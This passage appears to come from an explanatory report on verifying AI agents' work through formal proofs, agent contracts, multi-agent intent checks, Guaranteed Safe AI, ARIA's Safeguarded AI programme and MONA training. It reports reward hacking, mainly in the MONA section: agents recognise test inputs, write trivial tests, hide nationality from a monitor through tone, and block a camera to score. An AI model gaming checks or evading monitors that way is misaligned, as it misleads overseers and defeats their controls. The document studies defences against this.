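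A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant, since a mistranslation can make the problem easier. They should also check which assumptions the proof uses. Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, which shows whether the proof still relies on placeholders for unfinished steps. The kernel doesn't check whether a proof is interesting or explains why the result is true.

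### Code that comes with a proof

Programmers can apply the same method to software. An AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification, and a tool such as Dafny checks the proof. If the tool can't verify a step, the AI revises the program or the proof and tries again.

Suppose a program searches a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle of the remaining section. The obvious formula for the middle position is (low + high) / 2. If the computer stores positions as 32-bit numbers, the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647. When low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, their sum exceeds that limit and wraps around to −1,794,967,296, so the program looks at position −897,483,648 and fails. Tests on short lists would never reveal this. A proof would have to show that the middle always lies between low and high, which is false for this formula but true for low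 + (high − low) / 2.

A coding agent also can't pass this check by recognising the test inputs, as some agents did in the impossible programming tasks, because the proof covers every permitted input. It could still cheat by weakening the specification or adding a false assumption, so the specification must be kept where the agent can't edit it.

The proof holds only if the tool models the computer accurately. If the tool treats whole numbers as unlimited but the finished program uses 32 bits, the proof will miss the error above. A proof also can't show that the program receives correct data. Xia and colleagues describe a $1.78 million loss at the DeFi protocol Moonwell, caused by a wrongly configured price feed. Proving that the contract handled prices correctly would not have detected the wrong price. An AI tool was listed as co-author of a code change to the affected component, although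 Moonwell did not blame AI-written code in its report.

Lahiri's results, described earlier, measure whether AI-written specifications are right. They don't show how often an AI can write a whole program and prove that it meets a specification, or how much such proofs reduce failures once people use the software.

### Contracts for business decisions

Many business decisions have several acceptable results and no theorem to prove. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, adapts "design by contract", a method in which programmers state what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. In Song's version, a contract has five parts:

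b = (C, I, A, V, G).

C specifies the evidence and authority the agent needs before it acts, and I is the kind of request it handles. A is the set of acceptable outcomes, any one of which satisfies the contract. V is the procedure for judging a run, and G limits time, cost and tool use and lists absolute prohibitions. The contract applies to the whole run, including each tool call, whereas the constraint C(s, s′) covers only two states.

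One of Song's examples is an agent that decides whether to publish customers' product reviews. The table adapts its rules:

| Situation | Acceptable result | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The review meets the policy | Publish it and give a reason based on the policy | Tests and AI graders |
| The review contains personal data | Send it to a person | Routing outside the model |
| The policy service is down | Leave the review pending | Routing outside the model |
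| The review contains a spelling mistake | Publish it unchanged or send it to a person | No tool for editing reviews |

The business owner approves the intended behaviour, and an engineer helps specify the evidence. The contract also distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that something is absent. If a database of available capacity doesn't respond, the agent may not assume that capacity is zero. It has to hold off or hand the case to a person, and say what is missing.

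The judging procedure returns "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate". For safety rules, an indeterminate result counts as a failure. For quality rules, Song leaves it out of the calculation and reports it separately. If 80 runs pass a quality rule, 4 fail and 16 are indeterminate, the pass rate is 80/84, or 95.2%. That meets a 95% target even though the graders confirmed only 80 good results out of 100, so a manager would need to look at both the pass rate and the number of indeterminate results.

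Song also requires the agent to pass each safety scenario in all k repeated trials. This is better than an average, which can hide a rare but serious failure. However, a small k proves little. An agent that fails 26% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing ten trials in a row. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 passes in a row. Removing the editing tool avoids this uncertainty because the agent then can't edit a review through that system.

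The method as a whole has no measured results yet. Song says neither of the paper's two case studies is a controlled experiment on a named model, and considers other researchers' results, such as those from Bhardwaj's AgentContract-Bench, stronger evidence.

### When a request passes through several agents

In all these cases, the checker needs the right version of the constraint. That becomes harder when one agent summarises a request, another translates it into a plan and a third carries it out. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, analyse this problem in a draft for the IETF. Suppose Dana sends her next travel request through such a chain:

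| Who | What they pass on or do |
|---|---|
| Dana | Asks for a refundable flight that arrives by 9:00, for under $400 |
| First agent | Asks for a flight that arrives by 9:00, for under $400 |
| Second agent | Asks for a morning flight for under $400 |
| Third agent | Books a non-refundable flight that arrives at 11:30, for $390 |

The third agent met the constraint it received. If C₀ is Dana's constraint and Cₙ is the version that reaches the last agent, the chain is safe only if every result that satisfies Cₙ also satisfies C₀. Agents may therefore make the constraint stricter but never looser. Even if each of five agents has only a 2% chance of losing each of the four conditions, all four reach the end of the chain only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

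Jiang and colleagues compare places in a system to check against the user's original request. A check only at the end can't detect a change unless the original request has reached that point intact. Checks at every step can catch errors early, but a malicious agent won't honestly check itself. They recommend recording the original request where it enters the system, passing it along unchanged, and checking against it both along the way and at the end. Even an agent that can reach a tool directly shouldn't be able to bypass the final check.

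The starting point matters because a malicious app on the user's phone could invent a request and send it in the user's name. Usually only the phone can detect which app made the request and whether the user was there to approve it. The draft also warns auditors to look for missing steps as well as broken rules, since a log may contain no violation simply because nobody ran the consent check.

AP2 follows part of this advice by attaching the user's signed mandate to the final purchase, but it doesn't yet specify how one shopping agent should delegate to another. Jiang and colleagues set out requirements and leave the mechanisms to later documents, so there is nothing to measure yet. A signature can show that nobody changed the word "refundable", but two agents may still disagree about whether a ticket with a $150 cancellation fee qualifies.

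## What would outcome checking need outside closed systems?

CoW's settlement contract can enforce a limit price because the ledger records the result, shows it before the transaction ends, can undo it, and measures it in the tokens the user asked for. Most jobs outside a blockchain lack some or all of these features. Suppose Omar asks an AI agent to hire contractors to dry out his cellar for at most $6,000. His condition is that a sensor on the cellar wall shows a relative humidity below 60% on October 1.

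| What a DeFi check has | What Omar has | How bad work could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Balances on a ledger | A $20 humidity sensor | The contractor hangs it beside a dehumidifier |
| A result within the same transaction | One reading in October | The water comes back with the winter rain |
| Automatic reversal | Sealed walls and an empty budget | The sealant traps damp in the bricks |
| The tokens the user wanted | A percentage | The cellar is dry but smells of solvent |

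### Readings, delays and repairs

An imperfect sensor is still useful if its errors are random. Suppose 10 of every 100 such jobs fail, and the sensor wrongly passes 2 of the failures and wrongly rejects 5 of the 90 good jobs. Of the 87 jobs that pass, only 2.3% are bad. But if contractors choose where to hang the sensor, all 10 failures may pass. Then 10.5% of the passing jobs are bad, about the same as the 10% among all jobs, so Omar learns nothing from a pass.

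*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's account can confirm its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects. Zhu and Cai reviewed research up to August 2026 and found stronger evidence that agents can act in more places than evidence that anyone can verify their work or recover from their mistakes. Researchers often test verification and recovery only in settings they can reset.

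A measurement can also work where its makers tested it and fail elsewhere. The health software company Epic built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

Omar can deal with the delay by paying part of the price later. Suppose a contractor saves $1,200 by skipping the drainage, and there is a 70% chance that the winter will be wet enough to reveal it. If Omar holds back $1,500 until spring, the contractor loses $1,050 on average and still gains $150. To remove that gain, Omar would have to hold back at least $1,200 / 0.7, or about $1,714. The calculation is the same as for CoW's penalties.

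Withholding payment doesn't repair damaged walls, so if nobody can undo an action, the waiting period has to come before it. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin wrote *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* (2016) days after an attacker drained money from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The fund's code locked the money in a "child DAO" for 28 days, which greatly limited the damage. Buterin recommended adding such delays to other contracts.

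Buterin also explains why no single condition can capture some qualities. A fund might want a rule that nobody can steal 10,000 ETH from it. But a withdrawal of that size could be payment for a service the members approved, and even an approved payment could be theft if someone manipulated the vote. Formal methods can prove narrower claims, such as that a user will receive either the tokens they want or a full refund. Buterin doubts that anyone can prove "fairness", because the list of conditions may grow so long that it contains a bug.

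Research has the same problem. A program can confirm that an experiment's code runs, but deciding whether the experiment answers an interesting question takes judgement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In the first results from their open-ended evaluations, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Training may be part of the cause, since developers can easily reward only what a program can check. If so, a good score on checkable tasks is weak evidence about the rest of an agent's work.

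### Checking a plan before anyone acts on it

When nobody can undo the result, the checker has to reject bad plans in advance, and so has to predict what they would do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the most ambitious proposal of this kind. It has three parts:

- A world model predicts how an AI's action would change the world, and how uncertain that prediction is.
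- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the action meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

The settlement contract evaluates C(s, s′) on the real end state. Here the verifier evaluates it on the end states that the world model M predicts for an action a. In the probabilistic version, it approves the action only if:

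P(C(s, s′) is false, given a and M) ≤ δ,

where δ is the risk that society has agreed to accept. Nothing the AI produces takes effect without this approval, so people don't need to understand the AI itself, just as a DeFi user doesn't need to understand a solver.

One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before synthesis. Its world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the system accepts a sequence only if it can verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Another example is a self-driving car with monitors that check during the drive whether the road still matches the model's assumptions. If it doesn't, a simpler backup system takes over and brings the car to a safe state, because switching off the controller at speed would be dangerous.

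Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide:

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have fully audited, or one derived from the laws of physics |
| Specification | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | Formal conditions that people have written or audited |
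| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven limit on the chance of failure |

They argue that testing alone can't give strong guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare this with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later helped bring failures below 0.4% per decade.

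### How wrong can the world model be?

A proof about the model guarantees little about the world if the model is wrong. Suppose the verifier has proved that a plan of n steps is safe, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only about 37% for 1,000. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

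Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model this well. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, and the guarantee then weakens to match. Second, if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, accurate prediction must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in this one they are written down, so regulators can challenge them.

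The last reply gives a convincing reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the guarantees will be strong enough to use. Stated uncertainty helps only if it is accurate, and Epic's developers would presumably have expressed confidence in their sepsis tool. A powerful AI may contain an accurate predictive model that nobody can read, but the verifier needs one that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the plan to be safe in every case. The wider the range, the more useful plans the verifier will reject. If a delivery robot had to be safe whatever pedestrians did, the verifier might reject every plan that involved leaving the depot.

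The specification is the other weak point. "Harm" has disputed edge cases, and a measurable stand-in for it may stop tracking real harm once an AI optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that the AI can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimising. Like any plain constraint, such a specification doesn't protect what it leaves out. They also point out that most other safety methods need a specification too, and that AI could help by finding cases where two drafts conflict.

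Their most practical examples avoid defining harm. They include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Both resemble a token allowance because a short list specifies what the machine may do.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into testing these ideas. Its programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's joint first author. The programme aimed to show that AI could work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

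Both parts of that plan have changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" and says £18 million has moved to tools for writing and checking proofs.

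ARIA also dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes, though existing projects on such systems continue. One project's team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now backs eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. The cybersecurity projects' targets include code on millions of Android devices.

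Cybersecurity is a promising place to start. In an earlier US military programme, formally verified software held up against sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing the proofs took a great deal of work, which AI might reduce. Ammann warns that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit.

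ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. The programme, which ends in late 2027, has moved towards problems that need a smaller world model. Success there would show that AI can make proofs about software practical, but it would provide much less evidence about hospitals or power grids.

### Judging the steps

Omar could also have a surveyor approve each stage of the work, without waiting to see whether the cellar stays dry. In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for this kind of supervision for AI systems, which they called process-based. The outcomes of long-range forecasts or policy advice arrive too late to train on. Stuhlmüller and Byun also worried that systems trained on outcomes would learn to game the measures used to judge them.

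Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn a version of this idea into a training method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step i that maximises its present and future rewards:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

where γ is the weight on the future. MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", maximises only:

rᵢ + Aᵢ.

Here Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

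In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. These invented scores show the temptation:

| Tests the model writes | Score for tests | Score for code | What ordinary training credits to the tests | What MONA credits to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1 |
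| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests. Its measured scores were high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured scores were lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same scores for each step, so scoring the steps was not enough, and the training also had to stop crediting earlier steps with later rewards.

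The second experiment used invented loan applications. A model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The researchers arranged the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained in the ordinary way hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than should have been possible without knowing nationality. It had learned to signal nationality covertly through its tone. In one case, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA-trained model's score barely changed, and was about the best a model could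 achieve without using nationality.

In the third experiment, a simple program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the game ended when a camera saw a box go in. Programs that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in for two points, much as a contractor might hang Omar's sensor beside a dehumidifier. The MONA program pushed in only one box.

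An agent trained with MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than it would under ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would struggle to learn it.

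The overseer also can't use real results to improve the approvals. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the loan model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent may still try to persuade the overseer that a bad step is a good one.

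Both language-model experiments had only two steps, so the evidence on longer tasks comes from the box game. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, where they would increase monitoring first.

### Instructions with conditions attached

A user can specify both steps and results. On Stacks, a network that adds smart contracts to Bitcoin, users can attach "post-conditions" to an ordinary transaction, such as "at most 100 tokens leave my account". If the result breaks a condition, the network cancels the transaction's effects. In the strict mode, it also cancels them if the transaction moves any of the user's assets that the conditions don't mention. As with the shop database in τ-bench, this is possible because the ledger lists every asset.

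*EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), a draft proposal for Ethereum, would allow broader checks. A contract could inspect the changes that a transaction made to balances, stored data and code, and reject the whole transaction if any of them broke a rule. According to the proposal's discussion thread, the purpose is to let wallets restrict the outcomes of the transactions that users sign. Suppose a fake trading site offers a normal swap but adds a permission to spend the user's other tokens. A slippage limit would let the swap through, but a rule against new permissions would reject it.

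Buterin has since made this kind of overlap a general principle. In a February 2026 post, summarised in EtherWorld's *Vitalik’s New Take on Security & Human Intent*, he defines security as minimising the difference between what a user intends and what the system does. Someone who wants to "send Bob 1 ETH" gives the system only an address, which may contain a typing error or no longer belong to Bob. No single message captures the intent, so a system should collect several overlapping ones, such as the action, its expected result and a spending limit. It should go ahead when they agree and slow down when they don't. A language model's estimate of what the user would want can serve as another check, but should never be the only one.

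Buterin's *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026) describes how he applies this himself. His language model can read his messages and write to him, but needs his confirmation before it sends anything to anyone else. For a cryptocurrency wallet, he suggests letting the model spend up to $100 a day without approval. Riskier actions would need approval from both the person and the model, because he hopes they fail in different ways.

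The benefit depends heavily on the person and the model making unrelated mistakes. If each misses 5% of bad transactions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% get past both. If the person misses half of those the model misses, 2.5% get past both, and an attacker will look for those. In the $50.4 million AAVE trade, the quote, the signed minimum and the final payment all agreed, but none was independent of the others.

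Omar could therefore ask for a surveyor's approval of the drainage plan and a reading from a sensor he installs himself, and make the final payment in spring. A bad job would have to get past all three checks, which have little in common. But if the surveyor charges $400, Omar would spend a fifteenth of his budget on checking before digging starts.
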